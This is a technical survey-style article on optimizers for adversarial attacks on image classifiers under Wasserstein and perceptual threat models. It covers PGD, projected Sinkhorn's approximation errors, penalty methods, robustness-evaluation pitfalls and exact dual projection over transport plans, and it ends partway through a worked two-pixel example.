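# Attack optimizers for Wasserstein, perceptual and other non-Lp threat models

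## What these attacks optimize, and why projection is hard

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier, usually a neural network, gives it the wrong label. An attack is a program that searches for such alterations. Researchers run attacks mainly to measure a model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still labels correctly after every image has been attacked. This figure depends on the model, on which alterations the test permits, and on how well the attack searches among them.

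The permitted alterations form the threat set. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it for any distance $d$ and any budget $\varepsilon$. For images it reads

$$S(x) = \{\, z \in [0,1]^n : d(x,z) \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $x$ is the original image, written as $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Most work takes $d$ to be an Lp norm. Under L∞ the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value; under L2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Both are easy to compute, and both are poor guides to what people see. A slightly rotated photograph looks much the same to a person, yet it can lie far from the original in an Lp norm, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out. Mismatches of this kind are the reason for threat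 sets built on other notions of closeness, and those sets need other optimizers.

### The inner maximization and projected gradient descent

Whether a classifier errs is a yes-or-no fact with no slope to follow, so an attack climbs a loss $L$ instead, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the true label $y$ falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed this search inside a larger problem:

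$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{z \in S(x)} L(\theta, z, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, with the model's parameters $\theta$ held fixed. The outer minimization is adversarial training, which fits the model to the attacked images.

The standard tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name comes from minimization; here the steps go uphill.) Each iteration takes a step that raises the loss and then moves the result back into the threat set:

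$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{S(x)}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, s(\nabla L)\big), \qquad \mathrm{proj}_{S}(w) = \arg\min_{z \in S} \|w - z\|_2^2 .$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $s$ turns the gradient into a step. For L∞ attacks, $s$ keeps only the sign of each entry; for L2 attacks, it divides the gradient by its length. The projection returns the point of the set closest to $w$ in Euclidean distance, whatever distance defines the set.

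For the L∞ ball, the projection treats each pixel separately:

$$z_i = \min\big(\max(w_i,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; 0),\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; 1\big).$$

A pixel that starts at 0.95 with a budget of 0.1 may end anywhere between 0.85 and 1, so a step that lands on 1.08 goes back to 1. For the L2 ball, one shortens the change until it fits:

$$z = x + \min\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|w-x\|_2}\Big)(w-x),$$

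and then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Doing the two corrections in sequence does not always give the exact nearest point, but Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the result never leaves the threat set. The reason is simple. The original image already has legal pixel values, so clipping can only bring the altered image closer to it. All of this costs about as much as subtracting one image from another, which is negligible next to running the network forward and backward to get the gradient.

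Fast projection would be of little use if gradient ascent got stuck at a poor local maximum, and a neural network's loss is not concave and has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested this on L∞ balls around images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). For each of five examples, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar loss values and no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist. These results for L∞ balls may not hold for sets of another shape.

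### What a Wasserstein radius means

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats brightness as mass and asks how much work it takes to rearrange one image into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used it to define a threat set for image classifiers. They first scale each image so that its pixel values sum to 1. A cost matrix $C$ then lists the price $C_{ij}$ of moving a unit of mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$; in their experiments this is the straight-line distance in pixels. A transport plan $\Pi$ is a table whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ gives the mass that travels from $i$ to $j$. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

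$$d_W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi \mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \Pi^\top \mathbf{1} = z .$$

The first constraint makes each row of the table sum to its pixel's starting mass, and the second makes each column sum to its pixel's final mass. The objective and constraints are linear in $\Pi$, so this is a linear program.

A radius of 0.1 thus allows an attack to move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, or 5% by two, wherever in the picture that does the most damage. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, leave the images unscaled and multiply the radius by the total mass instead, $\delta = \varepsilon \mathbf{1}^\top x$, so $\varepsilon$ keeps the same meaning. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel gives a distance of exactly 1 on this scale if nothing falls off the edge, because the center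 of mass moves by one pixel and no transport plan can do that with a smaller average displacement. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore excludes even a one-pixel shift of the whole picture, although shifts are a usual argument for the metric.

Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference between Wasserstein and L∞ distance with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right moves all the mass the shortest possible distance, so the Wasserstein distance is small, but the pixel values change as much as they can, which makes the L∞ distance large. If every pixel instead becomes slightly grayer, the L∞ distance is small because no pixel value changes much, but the Wasserstein distance is large because mass from the left has to move halfway across the image. Robustness in one ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in the other.

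(The phrase "Wasserstein ball" has a second use in this literature. In *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), for instance, the ball surrounds the distribution of the whole data set, not a single image.)

### Why the projection gets hard

The Wasserstein ball is convex. Given two images in it, each with a plan that stays within budget, the average of the two plans is a valid plan for the average image, and it costs no more than the dearer of the two. Every outside point therefore has one nearest point in the ball, and a standard solver could find it. The trouble is the price. To project $w$, the solver must choose an image and a transport plan together:

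$$\min_{z,\,\Pi \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi \mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \Pi^\top \mathbf{1} = z, \;\; \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \varepsilon .$$

The transport plan has $n^2$ entries, which is about 615,000 for a 28-by-28 MNIST digit and over 22 billion for a color image of the size common in the ImageNet photo collection. Wu and colleagues note that a plan of the latter size does not fit in the memory of most graphics processors. PGD needs a projection at every iteration, and Wong and colleagues allowed up to 200 iterations per image on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10. Even checking whether an image lies in the Wasserstein ball requires solving a linear program, whereas the L∞ check only requires comparing pixel differences with the radius.

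One option is to use an approximate projection, which Wong and colleagues made fast by adding an entropy term. Another is to search outside image space. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes PGD over flows of mass, where projection takes much less computation. In first experiments, this cut the average time per image by a factor of around 160 compared with Wong and colleagues' attack, but the adversarial examples it found were about 1.2 times as far from the originals. This makes the attack weaker, which matters a great deal when measuring a model's robustness.

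*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) bounds its attacks by LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by the internal activations of a neural network. Because the network is nonlinear, the set of permitted images is not convex: two images can both be within the bound while the image halfway between them is outside it. A search for the nearest permitted image may therefore return one that is only locally nearest. There is no exact projection method, even a slow one. Liang and colleagues add that distances outside the common Lp norms mostly have no formula for the projection, so existing PGD methods do not apply without modification.

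Rotation and translation attacks hardly need pixel-space projection. Engstrom and colleagues describe each altered image by three numbers, an angle and two offsets, and search over those. Keeping the numbers in range is trivial, but the loss is hard to maximize because it has many spurious maxima over them. Other attacks use a displacement field, which moves pixels individually, with neighboring pixels constrained to move in similar ways. These attacks also search over parameters, but there are far too many to try every combination on a grid, as one can with three.

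### Penalties in place of projection

A penalty method, also called a Lagrangian method, drops the projection. The search may leave the threat set, but it pays for doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, maximize

$$L(z, y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,z) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where the charge is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. This needs only a gradient of the distance, so it works for nearly any threat set. The weight $\lambda$ is the weak spot. If it is too small, the search ends outside the set; if it is too large, the charge dominates and the search neglects the loss. The usual remedy is to run the whole optimization several times and raise the weight until the constraint holds, which is slow. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, report that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between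 images and between models. They work on the mirror image of the problem, finding the smallest change that causes an error, so their penalty falls on correct classification instead of on distance.

Their alternative, the augmented Lagrangian, combines a penalty with a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts as it runs. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) explains that the multiplier allows the constraint to hold without the penalty weight growing toward infinity, while the penalty pulls the search toward the permitted set when the multiplier is still badly estimated. The textbook version was too slow for attacks, and the method became competitive only after Rony and colleagues updated the multiplier at every step and smoothed its values. Liang and colleagues warn that penalty methods in general do not guarantee that the final image obeys the constraint, so the image has to be checked.

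### Two ways to get robust accuracy wrong

An attack that finds an error proves that the error exists. An attack that finds none proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the point in terms of risk, the expected loss on worst-case inputs. Any attack that stays within the rules gives a lower bound on the true risk, and they call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. For accuracy the direction flips:

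$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true worst-case accuracy} + \text{share of images with a missed error}.$$

The last term cannot be negative, so robust accuracy measured with a valid attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A weak optimizer raises the measured accuracy without any change to the model.

Most of a reported robust accuracy can come from adversarial examples that the attack failed to find. Uesato and colleagues attacked published defenses with a gradient-free search, which estimates slopes by trying small random changes. Robust accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, a defense tested on CIFAR-10, and from 75% to 0% for a denoising defense on ImageNet. An adversarially trained model stayed just under its original 47%. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two scored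 lower than their published figures, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. These evaluations used L∞ and L2 threat models, where projection takes one line of code. On the Wasserstein ball, Wu and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.005 with two optimizers, and measured 65.6% robust accuracy with the approximate projection and 3.4% with an exact one.

A high score may reflect a strong defense or a weak attack, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard evaluations still cannot distinguish the two. It suggests running a large pool of attacks and keeping the best result for each image. *AttackBench* (2024) had already ranked 102 attacks by how close they came to such a pooled optimum. It also found five programming errors in attack code, so some attacks are weak because of bugs. But a pool only allows comparison with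 other known attacks, and the pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* covers four Lp norms. Evaluators have far fewer optimizers to compare for Wasserstein or perceptual sets. The problem is worst when the same weak optimizer is used for both training and evaluation, because the model can learn to defeat that optimizer while keeping other errors.

The opposite fault is returning an image outside the threat set. The evaluator then counts an error even though the model may classify every allowed image correctly, so measured robust accuracy can come out too low. Clipping is a common cause. It is harmless for Lp balls, for the reason given above, but on a Wasserstein ball it removes mass, and the distance between two images of unequal mass is undefined. Rescaling the clipped image to restore its mass makes the distance defined, but the image may then lie outside the ball.

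*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) found both faults, a weak search and an invalid clipping step, in the attack of Wong and colleagues. That attack often used less than half of its Wasserstein budget, so its clipped images rarely left the ball. When Hu and colleagues strengthened the search and kept the clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%. Accuracy measured with both faults present is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true accuracy.

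Invalid examples are easier to catch than missed errors. Anyone with the original and attacked images can compute the distance between them and discard the example if it is too far away. Checking whether an attack missed an error requires either finding the error or proving that none exists. The proof methods common in 2019 could not do the latter for Wasserstein balls. These methods track the range of values each pixel can take, and Wong and colleagues showed that even a small Wasserstein budget can push any single pixel to its minimum or maximum, which makes the resulting bounds too loose to prove anything.

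## Projected Sinkhorn: an approximate projection onto the Wasserstein ball

Wong and colleagues built their attack as ordinary PGD with a new projection step, which they called projected Sinkhorn. The exact projection is too slow to run at every iteration, so they solved a slightly altered problem whose solution has a simple form.

### The entropy term

With $w$ as the image after the gradient step and $z$ as its projection, the altered problem is

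$$\min_{z,\,\Pi \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w-z\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log \Pi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi\mathbf{1}=x,\;\; \Pi^\top\mathbf{1}=z,\;\; \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\varepsilon .$$

Only the sum with the logarithm is new. It is the negative entropy of the transport plan, which is low when the plan spreads each pixel's mass over many destinations and high when all of a pixel's mass goes to one place. A large $\lambda$ gives this term little weight, so the result is close to the true projection. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the weight in a penalty method. Wong and colleagues used 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

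The entropy term is there for convenience. In the exact problem, many different plans can produce the same image, and the objective does not distinguish between them. With the entropy term exactly one plan is optimal, and ordinary calculus finds its form. Attach a multiplier $\alpha_i$ to each row constraint, a multiplier $\beta_j$ to each column constraint and a single multiplier $\psi \ge 0$ to the budget. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

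$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\, e^{\beta_j}, \qquad z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda}.$$

The plan is thus a table of values that decrease with distance, with each row and each column then rescaled by its own factor. A larger multiplier $\psi$ penalizes distance more, so more mass stays close to where it started. The multipliers determine everything else, and an MNIST digit has $2n+1 = 1{,}569$ of them, compared with about 615,000 plan entries.

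### Solving for the multipliers

Putting these expressions back into the problem leaves a function of the multipliers alone, called the dual:

$$g(\alpha,\beta,\psi) = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\beta\|_2^2 - \psi\varepsilon + \alpha^\top x + \beta^\top w - \sum_{i,j} e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1} e^{\beta_j}.$$

The dual objective is concave, and maximizing it gives the solution of the entropy-regularized projection problem. The algorithm updates one group of multipliers at a time and holds the others fixed.

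**The update for α.** Maximizing over $\alpha_i$ gives

$$\alpha_i = \log x_i - \log \sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1} e^{\beta_j}.$$

This rescales row $i$ of the plan so that it sums to the mass that pixel $i$ starts with.

**The update for β.** Write $S_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i} e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$. The derivative with respect to $\beta_j$ is zero when

$$w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda} = e^{\beta_j} S_j .$$

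On the left is the new value of pixel $j$, and on the right is the mass that the plan delivers there. Since $\beta_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, no elementary formula solves the equation. The Lambert function $W$ does: $W(t)$ is the number $u$ for which $u e^u = t$. With it the update is

$$\beta_j = \lambda w_j - W\big(\lambda\, e^{\lambda w_j} S_j\big).$$

**The update for ψ.** Here even the Lambert function is no help, because $\psi$ multiplies a different cost in every entry of the table. The algorithm takes a Newton step instead, dividing the slope of $g$ by its curvature:

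$$\psi \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \psi + \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\Pi_{ij} - \varepsilon}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2\,\Pi_{ij}}\right).$$

The multiplier on the transport cost increases when the current plan's cost exceeds the budget and decreases, though never below zero, when the cost is under the budget.

The loop repeats these updates until $g$ changes by less than about one part in ten thousand, then computes the image as $z = w - \beta/\lambda$.

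Projected Sinkhorn is named after Sinkhorn's iteration, an older algorithm that finds a transport plan between two known images by rescaling rows and columns in turn. In the projection problem the second image is unknown, so the Lambert update replaces the column step, and the budget adds the step for $\psi$. Wu (2020) recounts in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* that the error entropy introduces into the older problem decays exponentially as the entropy weight shrinks. But Wu and colleagues point out that the quadratic problem behind projected Sinkhorn is much less studied, and they list its convergence rate as unknown.

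Wong and colleagues did have a guarantee of another kind. The approximation, they explained, only affects how close $z$ is to $w$, while all of the constraints still hold. The argument is short. A converged run produces a plan that turns $x$ into $z$ at a cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan, so it cannot exceed $\varepsilon$ either. (Clipping pixel values afterwards can still push the image out of the ball, but that is a separate fault.)

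### Local transport plans

The dual has few unknowns, but the sums inside it still run over all $n^2$ pairs of pixels. Wong and colleagues therefore let mass move only within a 5-by-5 window around the pixel where it starts. Each row of the plan then has at most 25 nonzero entries, and one round of updates takes on the order of $25n$ operations instead of $n^2$, about 31 times fewer for an MNIST digit. Because the transport cost depends only on the direction and length of a move, the same 25 weights apply around every pixel, and the sums become convolutions, which GPUs compute quickly.

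On larger images, the method needs this saving to run at all. Wu estimates that a full transport plan for an ImageNet image takes about 28 gigabytes in single precision, even if mass can't move between color channels. Restricting transport to 5-by-5 windows reduces this to about 15 megabytes.

Attacks found under the restriction are still valid, because if a local plan reaches an image within budget, the cheapest unrestricted plan reaches it at the same transport cost or less. But the restriction can weaken an attack, because the ball also contains images that no local plan reaches. For example, Hu and colleagues point out that 5-by-5 windows cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels. More PGD iterations don't help, because every projection starts from the original image, so moves don't add up across iterations.

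Restricting transport plans to a local window hardly matters at a radius of 0.1, because the budget is too small to shift the whole picture by even one pixel. It matters a lot at large radii. Hu and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by 20% of the image width, which is more than five pixels, and measured an average Wasserstein distance of 4.2. An attack with local plans could not produce those images even with a radius of 5. Increasing the radius beyond $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, the distance from the center of the window to a corner, does not let the attack produce any new images.

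Wu and colleagues used the same 5-by-5 windows for all the optimizers they compared, including their own, so the window does not explain why projected Sinkhorn did worse than the others.

### The 2019 attack and its results

For the gradient step, Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, as in L∞ attacks, with a step size of 0.1. The attack starts with a small radius $\varepsilon$ and raises it in stages until the model misclassifies the image or the iterations run out. One run per image is therefore enough to plot accuracy against radius, where the accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the model still labels correctly when the attack reaches that radius. However, each radius gets only part of the iterations.

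The attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% on unaltered images to 3% at radius 0.1. Wong and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training, again varying the radius (from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10). The resulting model was 76% accurate at radius 0.1. The training lowered its accuracy on unaltered images, which Wu and colleagues later measured at 81.7%.

The attack was slow but practical. Hu and colleagues ran it against a standard MNIST model, and attacking the whole test set took 34 minutes on one GPU. The average radius needed to cause an error was 0.443.

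These were the first results for a new threat set, so there was nothing to compare them with. The 3% accuracy could hardly be far off, since a better attack could lower it by at most three points. The 76% was less reliable because the model had trained against the same optimizer that tested it, and stronger attacks later lowered it substantially.

### Where the projection lands

Wu and colleagues tested the projection without a classifier. They drew two random images of 400 pixels, $a$ and $b$, and scaled each to a total mass of 1. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.797. They then used projected Sinkhorn to project $b$ onto balls around $a$ and measured each result's distance from $a$ with an exact linear-programming solver.

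For a ball of radius 0.5, the projection of $b$ should be at Wasserstein distance 0.5 from the center, because $b$ is outside the ball and the nearest point in a convex set to a point outside it lies on the boundary. For a ball of radius 1.0, the distance should be 0.797, because $b$ is already inside and the projection should not move it. The table below uses $\lambda = 1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is Wu and colleagues' symbol for the entropy weight.

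| λ | Distance, radius 0.5 (correct: 0.500) | Iterations | Distance, radius 1.0 (correct: 0.797) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 20,000 | numerical failure | – | numerical failure | – |

Every projected point is too close to the center. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the projection onto the smaller ball lands only about half of the radius from the center. The error is clearer with the larger ball, because the original point was already inside it and the method still removed more than half of its distance from the center.

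This is consistent with the guarantee of Wong and colleagues, since all of these points lie inside the ball. But they are not the nearest points to $b$, and PGD must project to the nearest point, or one close to it, to keep the progress made by the gradient step.

The entropy term accounts for the gap. If two equally bright neighboring pixels swap half of their mass, the image does not change, but the plan becomes more spread out, which improves the altered objective, and the swap adds to the transport cost. The constraint limits the cost of the plan that the algorithm finds. A plan full of such swaps can reach the limit $\varepsilon$ while the true distance between the images is much smaller, because a plan without the swaps would produce the same image at a lower cost.

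The same preference affects points inside the ball. A plan that spreads mass slightly blurs the original. The output is a compromise between this blurred copy and $w$, so it moves toward the center of the ball even when no constraint requires it to.

The entropy term can outweigh the quadratic term, which is supposed to keep $z$ close to $w$. Spreading mass evenly over 25 pixels, instead of leaving it in place, lowers the entropy sum by $\log 25 \approx 3.2$, which lowers the objective by 0.0032 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. For two random images like $a$ and $b$, the quadratic term $\tfrac12\|a-b\|_2^2$ is only about 0.0008. The budget does not allow a fully even spread, but a partial one can still lower the objective by more than 0.0008.

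Wu and colleagues make a similar argument with a uniform image and $w = x$. The correct projection moves no mass, so the quadratic term is zero and the entropy sum takes its worst possible value, $-\log n$. They correctly infer that larger images need a weaker entropy term, because $\log n$ grows with the number of pixels. But this can only be a small part of the explanation, because $\log n$ rises from 6.7 for MNIST to 11.9 for ImageNet, whereas the $\lambda$ they used on ImageNet was at least 100 times the MNIST value. The shrinking quadratic term probably matters more. When a total mass of 1 is divided among $n$ pixels, squared differences between images fall roughly as $1/n$, and ImageNet images have 192 times as many pixel values as MNIST images.

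### Why small steps stay near the center

Projection onto an Lp ball leaves interior points unchanged, so an attack can reach the boundary in arbitrarily small steps. With projected Sinkhorn, each projection undoes part of the attack's progress toward the boundary.

As a rough model, suppose that each gradient step adds a distance $s$ from the center and each projection keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the total. The distance then settles at

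$$d = \frac{\rho\, s}{1-\rho},$$

however long the attack runs. For the interior point in the test above, $\rho$ was $0.356/0.797 \approx 0.45$ at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, which would hold the attack within about 0.8 of a single step from the original image. The real shrinkage is not a constant fraction, so the number is only illustrative. But it shows why extra iterations are no cure, and why the attack depends so heavily on step size.

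Wu and colleagues saw this dependence when attacking CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers at a radius of 0.005. PGD with projected Sinkhorn barely reduced accuracy at step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01, but made progress at 0.1 and 1.0. They attribute this to large steps putting $w$ far from the original, which makes the quadratic term big enough to compete with the entropy term. With large steps, however, the loss fluctuated between iterations and ended well below what their own optimizers reached. A step size of 1.0 also caused numerical overflow on most batches, so they used 0.1, as Wong and colleagues had.

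Even then, the attack stayed far inside the ball. Wu and colleagues attacked the first 100 MNIST test images with a budget of 0.5 and computed the exact distances. All the attacked images stayed within the budget, which again confirms the guarantee, but their average distance from the originals was 0.11. PGD with an exact projection averaged 0.49 before any correction of pixel values. Robust accuracy measured with the weaker attack at radius 0.5 therefore describes images at about a fifth of that distance on average.

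Growing the radius until the attack succeeds partly hid the problem, because an attack that fails at one radius can still succeed at a larger one, and the recorded radius is then too large. For example, projected Sinkhorn reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3% at a radius of 0.1, and exact projection does about the same at 0.005, one twentieth of that radius.

### Why less entropy is not a practical fix

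Raising $\lambda$ helps. On the same CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.005, increasing it from 3,000 to 10,000 lowered the measured accuracy from 85.7% to 65.6%. The model and the threat set were unchanged, so the 20-point drop came entirely from a solver setting.

But the projection takes longer to converge as the entropy weakens. The average number of inner iterations rose from 33 to 79 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and from 28 to 205 for the smaller ball in the 400-pixel test. PGD repeats the projection at each of its own iterations. Each inner iteration is also slow because it solves a nonlinear equation for every pixel. Wu and colleagues found that evaluating the Lambert function took between 26% and 32% of the running time.

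Projected Sinkhorn failed numerically at $\lambda = 2{,}000$ on MNIST, 20,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000,000 on ImageNet. On MNIST, it also failed at 1,500 for the two largest radii tested. One weak point is the update for $\beta$, which contains $e^{\lambda w_j}$. The brightest pixels in the 400-pixel test hold about 0.005 of the total mass, so at $\lambda = 20{,}000$ the exponent reaches about 100. In single precision, the exponential overflows when the exponent passes about 88. That would fit the failure in the last row of the table if the code ran in single precision. Careful programming could avoid computing that exponential, but the number of iterations would still grow with $\lambda$.

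Larger steps have similar limits. Hu and colleagues measured step size as a share of the image's total mass and got stable results up to 0.08 per pixel, but had numerical trouble beyond that. On MNIST, the running time rose from 1.8 to 3.0 hours as the step size increased from 0.02 to 0.08. So both ways of strengthening a projected Sinkhorn attack, weaker entropy and larger steps, slow it down and eventually make it fail.

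### The dispute over image-shaped perturbations

Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations follow the shapes in the original image. Subtracting the original from the attacked image reveals outlines of the object. They described this as a feature of Wasserstein perturbations, and it is an attractive one for a metric meant to capture image structure.

Wu and colleagues argue that the outlines come from the entropy term. Their own attacks, which use an exact projection or only a little entropy, move mass at just a few pixels and show no outlines. The optimizers also differ in other ways, so their Frank-Wolfe attack gives better evidence: when they gradually increased only the weight of its entropy term, the outlines appeared.

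The mechanism is the same spreading that causes the shrinkage. When every pixel passes some of its mass to its neighbors, the exchanges cancel wherever brightness is even. At an edge, more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than comes back. The difference between the two images is therefore largest along edges, as it is when a photograph is blurred and the original subtracted. Wong and colleagues had already reported that small values of $\lambda$ blur the image.

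To get clear outlines from projected Sinkhorn, Wu and colleagues ran it with a step size of 0.01 for 1,000 iterations. At the original step size of 0.1, their perturbations were often blurry and didn't clearly follow shapes, though they were still much denser than those from exact projection. Their pictures don't quite match the earlier ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest that slightly different scaling for display may be the reason.

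## Exact projection and Frank-Wolfe steps on the transport plan

Projected Sinkhorn works on images, so each projection has to find a new image and its transport plan jointly. Wu and colleagues' attacks search only over transport plans and compute the image from the plan by summing the mass that arrives at each pixel.

### The plan as the variable

A plan $\Pi$ produces the image $\Pi^\top\mathbf{1}$, the vector of its column sums. Substituting this into the attack leaves a problem in $\Pi$ alone:

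$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0} \; L(\Pi^\top \mathbf{1},\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi\mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \langle \Pi, C\rangle \le \delta,$$

where $\langle \Pi, C\rangle = \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}$ is the total transport cost and $\delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the total mass of the image. The reachable images are the same as before. Every image in the Wasserstein ball has a plan that costs at most $\delta$, and every plan that meets the two constraints produces an image in the ball. But checking the constraints no longer takes a linear program: one adds up the rows and computes one weighted sum. (The problem leaves out the upper limit on pixel values, which Wu and colleagues restore with a separate correction at the end.)

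The gradient also takes little compute. A unit of mass that arrives at pixel $j$ has the same effect on the loss wherever it came from, so the derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ is $\partial L/\partial z_j$. Every row of the gradient is therefore a copy of the ordinary image gradient, which one backward pass through the network computes.

Optimizing over plans instead of images only puts one linear layer in front of the classifier, so Wu and colleagues thought it unlikely to make the loss harder to maximize, and their attacks did converge quickly. However, many plans produce the same image, and a plan with a higher transport cost than necessary can use up the budget while the image stays well inside the ball. This hardly happened with PGD, whose attacked MNIST images used nearly the whole budget.

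### Dual projection

A PGD step adds a multiple of the gradient to the current plan and gives a table $G$, which usually breaks both constraints. The projection looks for the nearest valid plan:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \; \tfrac12 \|\Pi - G\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi\mathbf{1}=x, \;\; \langle \Pi, C\rangle \le \delta.$$

The norm is the Euclidean length of the table, read as one long vector. Wu and colleagues call their projection exact because it finds the nearest plan. The image from that plan may not be the nearest image, but PGD only requires a projection in the space where it takes its steps.

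Only the budget links the rows of the table. Without it, each row would be a small problem of its own. Dual projection therefore replaces the budget with a price $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. (This $\lambda$ plays the part that $\psi$ played in projected Sinkhorn and has nothing to do with the entropy setting there.) The dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = \min_{\Pi\mathbf{1}=x,\;\Pi\ge0} \; \tfrac12\|\Pi-G\|_F^2 + \lambda\big(\langle\Pi,C\rangle-\delta\big).$$

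Completing the square shows that the minimizing plan, $\Pi_\lambda$, is the projection of $G-\lambda C$ onto the plans with correct row sums. Each row goes onto a simplex, which is the set of nonnegative vectors with a given sum. The projection onto a simplex subtracts the same number from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \max\big(G_{ij}-\lambda C_{ij}-\tau_i,\; 0\big),$$

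with $\tau_i$ set so that row $i$ sums to $x_i$. Sorting the row's entries is enough to find $\tau_i$.

That leaves one unknown number, the price. The derivative of the dual is

$$g'(\lambda) = \langle \Pi_\lambda, C\rangle - \delta,$$

which is the amount by which the plan exceeds the budget. Since $g$ is concave, a positive derivative means that the price is too low and a negative one means that it is too high. Wu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the answer:

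$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{2\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}| + \max_i x_i}{\min_{i\ne j} C_{ij}}.$$

When the multiplier is above this limit, the entry for staying put exceeds every other entry in its row by at least the pixel's mass. The simplex projection then leaves all the mass in place, so the transport cost is zero and the multiplier must be too high. Bisection starts with the interval from zero to this limit, tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the correct multiplier.

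If correcting the rows already brings the plan within budget, the optimal multiplier on the budget constraint is zero. The projection therefore leaves a valid plan unchanged up to rounding, so repeated projections do not pull the attack toward the original image, whereas projected Sinkhorn does.

### Two pixels by hand

Take an image with two pixels, $x = (0.6, 0.4)$. Moving a unit of mass between them costs 1, and the budget is 0.1. Suppose the loss gradient is $(0, 1)$, so that brightening the second pixel raises the loss. The attack begins with the plan that moves nothing. A step of size 0.5 adds 0.5 to both entries of the second column:

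$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0\\ 0 & 0.4\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; G = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows now sum to 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. If the projection corrected only the row sums, the first row would become $(0.35, 0.25)$ and the plan would move 0.25, two and a half times the budget. The upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier for the transport budget is $(2\times0.9+0.6)/1 = 2.4$, so bisection starts at 1.2.

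| Price λ | Row one of $G-\lambda C$ | Row one after projection | Mass moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.6, 0) | 0 | price too high |
| 0.6 | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.6, 0) | 0 | price too high |
| 0.3 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 | budget met exactly |

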